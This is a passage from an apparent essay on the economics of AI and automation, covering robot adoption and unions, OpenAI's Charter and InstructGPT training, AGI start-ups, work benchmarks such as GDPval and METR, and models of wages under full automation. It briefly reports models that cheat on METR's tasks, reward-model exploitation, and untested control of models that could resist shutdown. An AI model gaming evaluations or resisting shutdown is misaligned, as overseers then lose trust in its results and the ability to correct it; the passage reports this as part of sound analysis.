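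He tested the prediction with data on robots in 53 countries from 1993 to 2013. Countries with higher union membership or stronger constitutional protection of labour rights went on to adopt more robots per worker. The relationship was stronger in industries with large sunk costs, such as carmaking, where a press that stamps car bodies is of little use to anyone else. In highly unionised countries, carmakers tend to have many robots but relatively little capital per worker overall, as the model predicts. In 2013 US carmakers used 20 fewer robots per thousand employees than those in Germany and Spain, despite the country's reputation for adopting technology early.

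Japan doesn't fit this explanation well. Unions cover well under 20% of workers there and almost all workers in France, yet carmakers in both countries had about 100 robots per thousand employees. Japan's population is ageing quickly, and other research links ageing to robot adoption because it makes middle-aged factory workers scarce. Presidente controlled for broad differences between countries, but he warns that industry-level figures can't rule out other explanations and that his results are not necessarily causal.

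### Workplaces where employees have a say

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, had data on individual workplaces, which let them ask why technology and worker representation go together. They used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, a quarter of which had a union, works council or similar body. After allowing for size, industry, country and other differences, these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics to improve production or services. (About 7% of all the workplaces used robots and 45% used data analytics.)

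Belloc and colleagues found little sign that firms automate to escape powerful workers, although the link between representation and technology, taken alone, fits that view. Recent strikes did not explain the difference, though an earlier version of Presidente's paper had found more robots in industries with a history of strikes. Workplaces that had cut staff were no more likely to use robots, whether or not they had representation. The link between representation and technology also appeared only where local representatives had the least influence on pay, because employers and unions set wages mostly at industry or national level.

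The important factor seemed to be how much say employee representatives had over the way people worked. The table compares workplaces with and without employee representation.

| Representatives' influence | Robots (percentage points) | Data analytics (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none over training | +0.9* | +1.3* |
| Moderate or great over training | +2.9 | +8.0 |
| Little or none over working time | +0.5* | +1.2* |
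| Moderate or great over working time | +3.9 | +8.4 |
| No layoff decisions arose | +0.1* | +4.0 |
| Little or none over layoffs | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| Moderate or great over layoffs | +2.8 | +6.1 |

\* Not statistically different from zero.

Belloc and colleagues conclude that worker representation helps firms retrain people and reorganise work around new technology. Workers on the shop floor often know things that managers need to know before installing a machine, and they are more willing to share them if they don't expect to lose their jobs as a result. The figures on training and working time support this. The figures on robots and layoffs are more ambiguous. Robots were more common where representatives had more influence over dismissals, but where dismissals had not come up, robots were no more common than elsewhere. This is roughly what one would expect if some firms buy robots because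 people are hard to dismiss.

The researchers also studied Italian firms, whose workers gain the right to set up a representative body once the firm has more than 15 employees. Firms just above and just below that threshold should be similar in other ways, so comparing them gives better evidence of cause and effect. Representation raised investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points but had no clear effect on robots. It also increased training, with no detectable change in hiring, departures or workforce growth. The robot result doesn't settle whether Presidente's explanation is right, especially since small Italian firms are very different from carmakers with huge sunk costs.

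Secure, well-paid workers can save a firm money. They leave less often, so the firm recruits and trains fewer replacements. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the share of workers who leave for another employer each month is 1 percentage point lower in jobs that pay 18.9% more. Training is also a better investment when people stay. So some of the rent in a wage (the pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere) buys loyalty and effort, and an employer who cut it might end up with higher costs overall.

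These savings do not always keep firms from replacing workers with machines. A loyal employee costs less than a resentful one, but if a firm automates the whole job, nobody is left to resign, so the firm no longer needs to pay for loyalty. Cooperation is worth most to firms that still need people to work with the technology, as most of these European firms did.

### From single-task machines to AI

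The machines in these studies each did one task or a few closely related ones. But the rule that firms choose the cheaper way to do a task should also apply to AI. The tax gap should persist too, since employers pay no payroll tax on AI subscriptions.

AI may put different workers at risk than earlier automation did. Between 1980 and 2016, groups with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks to machines, while those in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution lost 15% to 20%. AI that does desk work could affect well-paid professionals, including some whose licences let them charge more. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a licence only makes a worker more expensive, which gives firms more reason to replace them. In practice, it can also make replacement illegal, as when only a doctor may sign a prescription. The minimum-wage evidence is of little use for these jobs because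 they pay far more than the legal minimum.

AI could also shift the power to hold up a firm from its workers to an AI developer. A firm that rents software by the month has less money sunk in equipment, and a strike threatens it less if the software can keep working. But a firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around one developer's system may find it expensive to stop using that system. The developer could then raise its price for the same reason that workers could demand more once the plant was built.

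The reassurance about new jobs is the hardest part to apply to AGI. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that every group of workers can do some tasks that no machine can do, and their formulas describe the automation of a small number of tasks at a time. These assumptions are realistic for robots and office software, but perhaps not for AGI, which could do both the painting and the made-to-order designs in the door example.

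These studies also provide little evidence about the cost of keeping a machine under control. If a painting robot malfunctions, it ruins some doors until someone switches it off. The measured gains from automation come from machines like this, so they don't include the supervision costs that AI agents might add.

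## AI developers set out to sell labour, 2018 to 2026

Unlike makers of industrial robots, who sold machines for particular tasks, several AI developers have aimed to automate work in general, and have said so in founding documents, sales pitches and advertisements.

### A goal defined by work

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, published a charter in April 2018 promising to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about the labour market, since a system could meet it without being conscious or resembling a person, as long as it did the work better. Reporters at the time mostly saw AGI as a goal about intelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the goal as making machines smarter than people.

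The Charter sets a lower bar than the definition of AGI used here, because it requires "most" valuable work rather than nearly all of it. It also leaves out price. A system that outperformed every lawyer but cost $2,000 an hour to run would count as AGI for legal work, even though most law firms would keep their lawyers. OpenAI measured its success by whether AI could replace workers, but it did not say that it wanted to put people out of work. It promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or concentrate power too much, and to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first.

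The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) and left out the Charter's definition of AGI. He wrote more about who would hold power, and suggested that governments might need "new economic models" so that everyone could share in the wealth. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift of attention from the future to the present.

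### Teaching a model to follow instructions

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluently but was poorly suited to replacing workers. It was trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it tended to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a webpage containing the first request might well list similar ones.

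Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI fixed this with the help of about 40 contractors. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
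3. InstructGPT practised on 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns rankings into scores with a formula:

> chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. During the third step, the researchers also penalised InstructGPT for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Otherwise it might have learned to give strange answers that the reward model overrated and no person would want.

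Contractors then compared the models' answers, without having to consider which model had more knowledge. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

Judges preferred the small InstructGPT model because it attempted the task it was given, whereas GPT-3, which had more knowledge because of its size, often just continued the text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the additional training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing and data used in the original training. The result doesn't show that the small model was more capable, and on a test of truthfulness it did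 slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The contractors who judged the answers had also helped to train the model, but others who had not preferred InstructGPT about as often.

This kind of training promised to cut businesses' compute and supervision costs, because a model with a hundredth of the parameters needs far less compute for each answer, and one that follows its instructions needs less checking. Ouyang and colleagues found that when the models were given a text to work from, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its training data contained very little French or code. That mattered commercially because no developer could afford to have people train a model on every task a customer might think of.

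Ouyang and colleagues called the new models "easier to control", and OpenAI made them the default for its business customers in January 2022. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. The researchers had worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in exchange for better behaviour, but they found ways to keep it small. This meant OpenAI could make its product well behaved and still useful.

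But the control customers were buying was mostly instruction-following. InstructGPT could not act in the world or resist being switched off, so the experiment could not test whether people could control a model that could. InstructGPT also usually did what users asked even if the result might cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for it. Customers notice every day whether a model does what they ask, so developers profit from improving that. Developers have a weaker commercial reason to prevent a rare loss of control that no customer has yet experienced.

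### Wages as a market

By 2024 some companies were advertising AI's lack of workers' rights as an advantage. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans". On another, it promised that its agents "won't complain about work-life balance". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, admitted to SFGate that the billboards were somewhat dystopian, but said that boring messages don't attract attention. Artisan was still hiring people when it announced $25 million of new investment in April 2025. The billboards are better evidence of what Artisan thought would interest employers than of what its software could do.

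Three researchers who were more serious about the goal launched Mechanize that same month. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy". They expected most of the value of AI to come from ordinary work, not from a few exceptionally intelligent machines. They called the potential market "absurdly large", estimating that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the US and about $60 trillion worldwide.

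Mechanize builds simulated workplaces. A developer puts its AI model into one and gives it a job, such as adding a feature to a program or finding out why an application has crashed. Software grades the result, and the developer uses the grades to train the model, much as OpenAI used the reward model's scores. Barnett and colleagues thought this training could fix the weaknesses of 2025's models, which were unreliable and often strayed from the task in long projects.

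Many people disliked the idea. Fortune reported that social media users ridiculed Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders, and questioned the integrity of Epoch AI, the research institute he had co-founded. Investors nonetheless put $9.1 million into Mechanize at a valuation of $500 million, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). In August 2026, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was discussing a deal worth more than three times that valuation. The following month, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed another, that Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's staff.

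Google seems to have wanted help with AI that writes software, where it was behind its rivals, so the deal doesn't prove that it shares Mechanize's larger ambition. But Mechanize's method has spread. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has invested in another start-up that simulates jobs for AI agents.

The wage figures exaggerate what anyone could earn by selling AI labour. US employees' pay, including benefits, was only about $15 trillion in 2024, according to the national accounts. More importantly, employers will pay less for AI because they also bear the costs of checking its work and of its mistakes. In the earlier example, with a worker at $46 an hour and an AI that fails 1% of the time, the employer would pay at most $24.50 for the AI, or 53% of what the worker costs. If developers competed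 until the price fell to the $4 cost of compute, they would collect only 9%. Of Mechanize's $18 trillion, 53% is about $9.6 trillion and 9% is about $1.6 trillion. The market would shrink further if, as Wiener expected, competition from machines pushed wages down.

### Revenue and investment

Developers' actual sales are a tiny fraction of either figure, though they are growing very quickly. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that the annualised revenue of its rival Anthropic exceeded $65 billion at the end of July. These unaudited figures project recent sales over a full year. The latest figures for the two companies add up to about 0.75% of Mechanize's figure for US pay.

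Not all of this revenue comes from replacing workers. The published totals combine sales of subscriptions that help an accountant work faster with sales of agents that do the accountant's job, and they include sales to customers who don't use AI for work.

Investment is much larger than revenue. The *Financial Times* counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026, up 77% in a year, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The total includes data centres for ordinary cloud services and advertising. In April, Altman acknowledged that it looked odd for OpenAI to buy so much compute while its revenue was "relatively small", and explained it by his belief in a future of universal prosperity. Investors also have a financial reason to hope that AI will do a large share of paid work, because few other markets are big enough to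 repay this spending.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that this ambition to imitate people had led AI in a harmful direction. He did not oppose all automation, but he thought researchers, managers and governments each had too much reason to choose it over augmenting workers.

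Human performance is a clear target for researchers. They can tell when a program reads an X-ray as well as a radiologist, but it is harder to set a target for a tool that would let radiologists do something nobody has done before. Managers can often automate an existing process one task at a time, but to get the most from augmentation, they may have to redesign jobs and retrain people before they know whether the change will be profitable.

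Governments encourage automation by taxing labour more heavily than machines. Brynjolfsson compared two businesses that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll and income taxes. Governments therefore seem to be working against their own interests by favouring the kind of business that brings in less tax revenue.

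Brynjolfsson called this a trap because it could become hard to escape. When a machine assists workers, they are still needed, so they can demand a share of what it helps them produce. If it replaces them, they lose that bargaining power, and perhaps also the political influence they would need to change the taxes or the direction of research.

He also thought that imitation misses most of what technology can offer. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. This is a good argument against building machines that only copy existing work, but it is less convincing against AGI, which might also invent new things. Augmentation is better only while people can still contribute something the machine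 can't.

### Developers who say they sell augmentation

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that people will matter more as AI improves, because they will set its direction, make trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. Even if that is true, most people could still be left without work. If one manager can direct ten agents that do the work of ten employees, the manager's judgment becomes more important, but the ten employees lose their jobs.

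Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, quote a similar reassurance from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who expects people using AI to replace people who don't. Hazra and colleagues instead see a rapid shift from assistance to automation, because firms are drawn to any technology that does skilled work much more cheaply. They cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task in 55.8% less time. If all programming sped up by that much, a firm with a hundred programmers could do the same work with 44. To keep them all, it would need more than twice as much work. Software may be cheap enough to make that possible, but the example shows how a tool that helps one worker can replace another.

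Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Lilly Irani, a social scientist, go further. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, reject five arguments that they often hear from people who build AI and robots:

| Argument for automation | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody wants these jobs | Low pay, poor safety and lack of control make many jobs unpleasant, and employers could change that |
| There are not enough workers | Shortages often come from bad pay and conditions, which machines leave as they are |
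| AI will augment people, not replace them | Employees who work with a system may end up training it to take over |
| Automation creates better jobs | Displacement has outweighed new work for 30 years, and many of the new jobs involve tending unreliable machines |
| People will have more free time | Workers need bargaining power to turn higher productivity into shorter hours |

Riek and Irani's best evidence against the augmentation argument comes from recruitment staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise. Both groups worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them, and after a year they had unintentionally automated important parts of their own jobs. On leisure, Riek and Irani point out that washing machines and refrigerators did not reduce the hours American women spent on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose.

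They describe their article as "a motivated literature review". Some of their examples weaken the case that machines will replace people. A Japanese nursing home abandoned a robot for lifting patients within days, because residents found it uncomfortable and care workers wanted to use their own hands. Many supposedly automatic systems need people to step in when they fail. These examples suggest that employers may spend money on automation and still need workers, though perhaps in worse jobs.

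Riek and Irani are more persuasive when they argue that power in the workplace affects how firms use a machine. At a German workshop with strong unions, skilled machinists decide how to use advanced machine tools to make each part. At the US factories they compare it with, engineers specify the details and machinists carry them out. The equipment alone doesn't determine whether a job gets better or worse. But the machinists' bargaining power depends on their employer still needing them, so the German example is less reassuring about AI that could do the whole job.

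### How researchers measure substitution

Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure directly whether AI can do paid work. In September 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval*, a test based on its Charter's idea of economically valuable work. OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to supply 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared an AI system's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

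In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored about 39%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's researchers found that models did the tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, but this left out supervision. A professional needed about 400 minutes for the average task, and about 110 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the ones that aren't good enough. With a 39% success rate, the average task takes

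> 110 + 0.61 × 400 = 354 minutes

which saves only about 12% of the professional's time. At 83%, if reviewing takes as long as before, the same calculation gives 178 minutes and a saving of more than half. So better models can save far more labour even if a person still checks everything. GDPval also makes the work easier than a real job in some ways. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and nobody has to discover what the client wants, revise a draft after feedback or do anything physical.

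Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a much harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete. The projects included architectural designs, video animation, games and data analysis. Half had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

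The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By early 2026 the best score had risen to only about 4%. That score predates many of the models released during 2026, so it may understate what AI can do now. Agents often failed because their work was poor or incomplete, and sometimes because the files were damaged.

The gap between 83% and 4% arises partly because the two benchmarks test different work. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well, while many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional designs. A freelance project also fails if one essential part is missing. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need teamwork or frequent contact with a client, so its score could overstate how many whole jobs an agent could take over.

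METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can manage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and an 80% horizon of about fifteen minutes. A simple curve fits both points:

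> chance of success = horizon / (horizon + length of task)

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete at least half of tasks that take human experts 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, and it has since had trouble scoring models that cheat. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months.

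An employer can't necessarily leave an agent with a 16-hour horizon alone for two working days. If its success rate fell with task length along the same curve as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the agent would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, and reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Newer models may follow a different curve, but failure rates of a few per cent mattered to the employer in the earlier cost comparison. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because software can usually check the answer, the agent rarely has to deal with other people, and mistakes in the test harm nobody.

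## Economic models of full automation, 1983 to 2026

None of these tests shows that AI can do all paid work. Some economists have assumed that it eventually will, and have asked whether employers would still hire anyone. Their models rarely predict unemployment in the usual sense, because wages in them can fall until everyone who wants a job has one. The danger is that jobs won't pay enough to live on. In some of the models wages fall towards zero, while in others they end up higher than they were before machines could do any of the work. The difference comes from a few assumptions, mainly about how closely AI can replace people and what else is scarce.

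### Leontief's horses

In 1982 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned that computers were taking over white-collar jobs, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his view that human labour might not remain the "principal factor of production". He developed the idea in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus reposted in 2015. He argued that steam engines had replaced muscle but made workers more valuable, because somebody had to guide the machines, whereas computers could do the guiding too. Leontief thought a machine could in principle replace anyone who works "by following specific instructions", and that people would lose their importance in production as horses had after tractors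 arrived.

The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and only three million horses in 1960, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Before that decline, horses had remained in use through a century of new technology. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in 1830 to one in 1833. But horses were also needed to carry people and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine, unlike the railway, replaced horses in nearly all their jobs at once.

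Leontief also explained why lower pay would not save workers' jobs. A farmer who cut his horses' oats could put off buying a tractor, but tractors kept improving and a horse can't live without food. People need more than horses do, so their wages have even less room to fall. He warned against taking comfort from rising labor productivity, too. If a telephone exchange replaces its 1,500 operators one by one with automatic switches, the number of calls per operator keeps rising and is highest just before the last operator leaves.

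His forecast was wrong for the next four decades. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since, and median real wages have not fallen. For workers, the computers of those years were more like the railway than the tractor. *What about the horses* points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and that they own the AI systems, so they can spend the gains on things other people make. Leontief joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. He expected people to need something similar, and proposed shorter working hours and government payments.

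### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson combined the good and bad parts of the horses' history in one model, which he announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and developed in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, ordinary computers help people do their jobs, so wages rise as computers get cheaper. A machine intelligent enough to do a person's whole job is at first too expensive for anyone to buy. Once its price falls to the cost of a worker, no firm will pay a person more than the machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices.

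Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. At that rate, a worker who earned $46 an hour when the machines became competitive would earn $23 two years later and about $1.44 after ten years. Hanson noted that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive if a machine costs less than that to keep running.

With Hanson's cautious figures, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Even if people could no longer earn a living from work, they could become much richer if they kept a constant share of the machines and other capital.

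### Two thresholds

Hanson's intelligent machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so ten machines and ten people produce as much as twenty people. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how close two inputs are to being perfect substitutes. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to use about 2% more AI for each worker. Their use of AI rises by more than its price falls, so they spend more on AI relative to wages. If σ is below 1, the same fall in price leads them to spend less on AI relative to wages.

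Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, shows that this number has two thresholds. When firms use more AI, labour's share of income falls if σ is above 1, but wages fall only if σ is above 1/α. Here α measures how important other capital, such as buildings and vehicles, is to production. The model combines the three inputs as follows:

> output = (other capital)^α × (human work^ρ + AI work^ρ)^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

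Suppose α is 1/3, which puts the threshold for wages at 3. People supply 1 unit of work throughout, other capital stays fixed, and AI work rises from 1 unit to 4. In a competitive market workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output, and so

> new wage / old wage = ((1 + 4^ρ) / 2)^((1 − α − ρ)/ρ)

At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.5^(1/3), or 1.14, so wages rise by about 14%. At σ = 5, ρ is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.89, so wages fall by about 11%. The table gives other values.

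| Elasticity σ | Wage | Output | Labour's share of output (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +119% | +37% | 53% |
| 2 | +14% | +72% | 22% |
| 3 | no change | +76% | 19% |
| 5 | −11% | +79% | 17% |
| Perfect substitutes | −26% | +84% | 13% |

A worker's pay depends on total output and labour's share of it. At σ = 2, labour's share falls by a third, but output grows enough to make up for the loss. At σ = 5, the share falls by half, and output does not grow enough to make up for it.

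Wages fall in this example because the amount of AI quadruples while the stock of buildings, vehicles and power lines stays the same. If other capital grew at the same rate as the combined work of people and AI, wages would rise by about 19% at σ = 5 and would not fall at any value of σ. The threshold of 1/α therefore matters mostly when AI spreads faster than firms can build other capital.

Yango uses σ = 2 and regards that as cautious, because most estimates for capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 1.3. Those estimates are a poor guide to AGI, since they measure how easily firms could replace people with machines that needed people to run them. A machine able to do every job would push σ well above that range. Yango acknowledges that there are few direct estimates for AI.

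Pay can be high even when labour's share of output is tiny. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that wages can be high under full automation if people still add something to what machines produce alone. A simple example is an economy in which output equals K + √(K × L), where K is the amount of machinery and L the number of workers. This economy can run without anyone working. With one worker and 100 machines, output is 110 and the wage is 5, or 4.5% of output. With one worker and 10,000 machines, the wage is 50, though labour's share is only 0.5%.

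### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

The speed of investment is central to Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do harder ones. Each advance pushes people into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. But it also makes the economy more productive, which leaves more to invest. As capital accumulates, human labour becomes scarcer relative to capital, and wages rise.

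Wages can keep rising forever if there are always enough harder tasks for people to do. If human ability has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because a person's work is then worth no more than that of a machine that can do the same things. Korinek and Suh simulated this second case with full automation taking 20 years and 5 years. Wages rise at first and then fall sharply as machines take over the remaining work. They can start to fall well before full automation if automation outpaces investment.

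In this model, rising wages would also not be good evidence against eventual full automation. Pay could rise every year in an economy where the hard tasks never run out, or in the early years of one where they do.

### Restrepo: "We won't be missed"

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens after AGI arrives. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model of automation with Daron Acemoglu and now sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace a person in any job, including physical jobs, and that total compute grows without limit. Compute here also includes machinery and energy.

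He divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or advancing science. Otherwise its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His suggested examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. (The podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, point out that people usually mean something else by a bottleneck in AI, namely a step that a machine can't yet do.)

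An invented economy of ten people illustrates the argument. Everything they want comes in baskets. Each basket takes one day's work farming and one day's work supplying power, and anyone can do either job. Before AI, five people farm and five supply power, so together they make five baskets a day and each earns half a basket.

Then AI becomes able to do both jobs. A day of farming takes 10 units of compute and a day of power supply takes 30, so AI can make a basket with 40 units. People are now most useful in power supply, because each of them saves 30 units of compute there but only 10 on the farm. If the economy has 4,000 units of compute a day, its output is

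> (4,000 + 10 × 30) / 40 = 107.5 baskets

The ten workers are now equivalent to 300 more units of compute. In Restrepo's terms, output has become additive in compute and labour. Before AGI, people and machines typically depend on each other, and more machines make each person more productive. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, people and machines contribute separately, and adding machines no longer makes a person's work more valuable.

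The same calculation gives the wage. A worker saves 30 units of compute, which could make three-quarters of a basket, so the wage is 0.75 baskets a day. Anyone who asked for more would lose the job to AI. Employers have no reason to pay much less, because without the worker they would have to use scarce compute. So people would still have jobs, but their pay would depend on what it costs to replace them with AI.

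With ten times as much compute, output rises to 1,007.5 baskets and the wage stays at 0.75. Labour's share falls from 7% to 0.7%, and it tends to zero as compute keeps growing. Restrepo's paper is called "We Won't Be Missed" because if half the workers stayed at home, output would fall by less than 0.4%, whereas before AGI it would have halved.

The limit also applies to supplementary work. Suppose replacing a portrait painter for a day takes 50 units of compute, worth 1.25 baskets. If painters charged more than that, customers would switch to AI. Painters may still do all of this work, but only because they charge too little for it to be worth automating.

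Restrepo compares human and machine computing to show how far the labour share might fall. Estimates of the human brain's capacity range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10^25 between them, so

> people's share = 8 × 10^25 / (machine computing + 8 × 10^25)

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income could be at most 7.4% if machines supply 10^27 operations per second, and at most 0.8% if they supply 10^28. Labour now receives about 60% of income.

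These figures depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If each person's brain performs 10^18 operations per second, people's share would be 89% in the first case and 44% in the second. Restrepo puts the world's current computing at about 10^21 operations per second, a millionth of what the first case assumes. But he cites an estimate that the eventual maximum is 10^54, which would make people's share negligible under either brain estimate.

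### Would workers be better off than now?

In the example, workers earn 0.75 baskets after AGI, up from 0.5 before it. Restrepo proves that average wages can't be lower than they were without AI if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less in the AGI economy than they would in the zone, moving them to the zone would raise total output. But total output in a competitive market is already as high as it can be, so they can't earn less.

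His discussants at the conference where he presented the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), were less confident. In *Discussion*, they object that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today already benefit from a partly automated economy. In the example, suppose AI has learned to farm but not to supply power, and there is plenty of compute. All ten people work in power supply while AI grows the food. The economy makes ten baskets a day, and because human labour is the only thing limiting output, workers earn a full basket each. When AI learns to supply power as well, their pay drops from 1 basket to 0.75.

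Both claims are correct and differ only in their starting point. Restrepo also finds that wages can fall suddenly when AI learns the last job a group of workers can do. He expects a smoother change if AI systems can already do the work and firms are waiting for enough compute. In that case, firms automate each job only when it becomes worthwhile, and workers never earn a large premium that they could later lose.

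### Comparative advantage

Many economists respond to fears about full automation by citing comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon did in 1965. People in the basket economy have a comparative advantage in power supply, where replacing them takes more compute.

As in the earlier example of reports and repairs, that doesn't guarantee good pay. Restrepo explains why by comparing AGI to a country that trades with a country of humans. If AI did only farming and left power supply to people, food output would grow with compute while power output stayed the same, so the economy would gain by having AI supply power too. Likewise, a huge country trading with a tiny one may produce both goods, and its costs then set their prices. The tiny country can specialise, but it has to accept those prices.

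Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles of haulage if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does, so the horse is relatively better at ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough a day could let the horse do one of them and use the tractor for an extra 10 ton-miles of haulage. If the extra haulage earns him $1 a day and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, he is better off without the horse.

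Restrepo's model does not account for what people need to live on. A wage of 0.75 baskets is better than a wage of 0.5, but it is still not enough for someone who needs a whole basket to live.

### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

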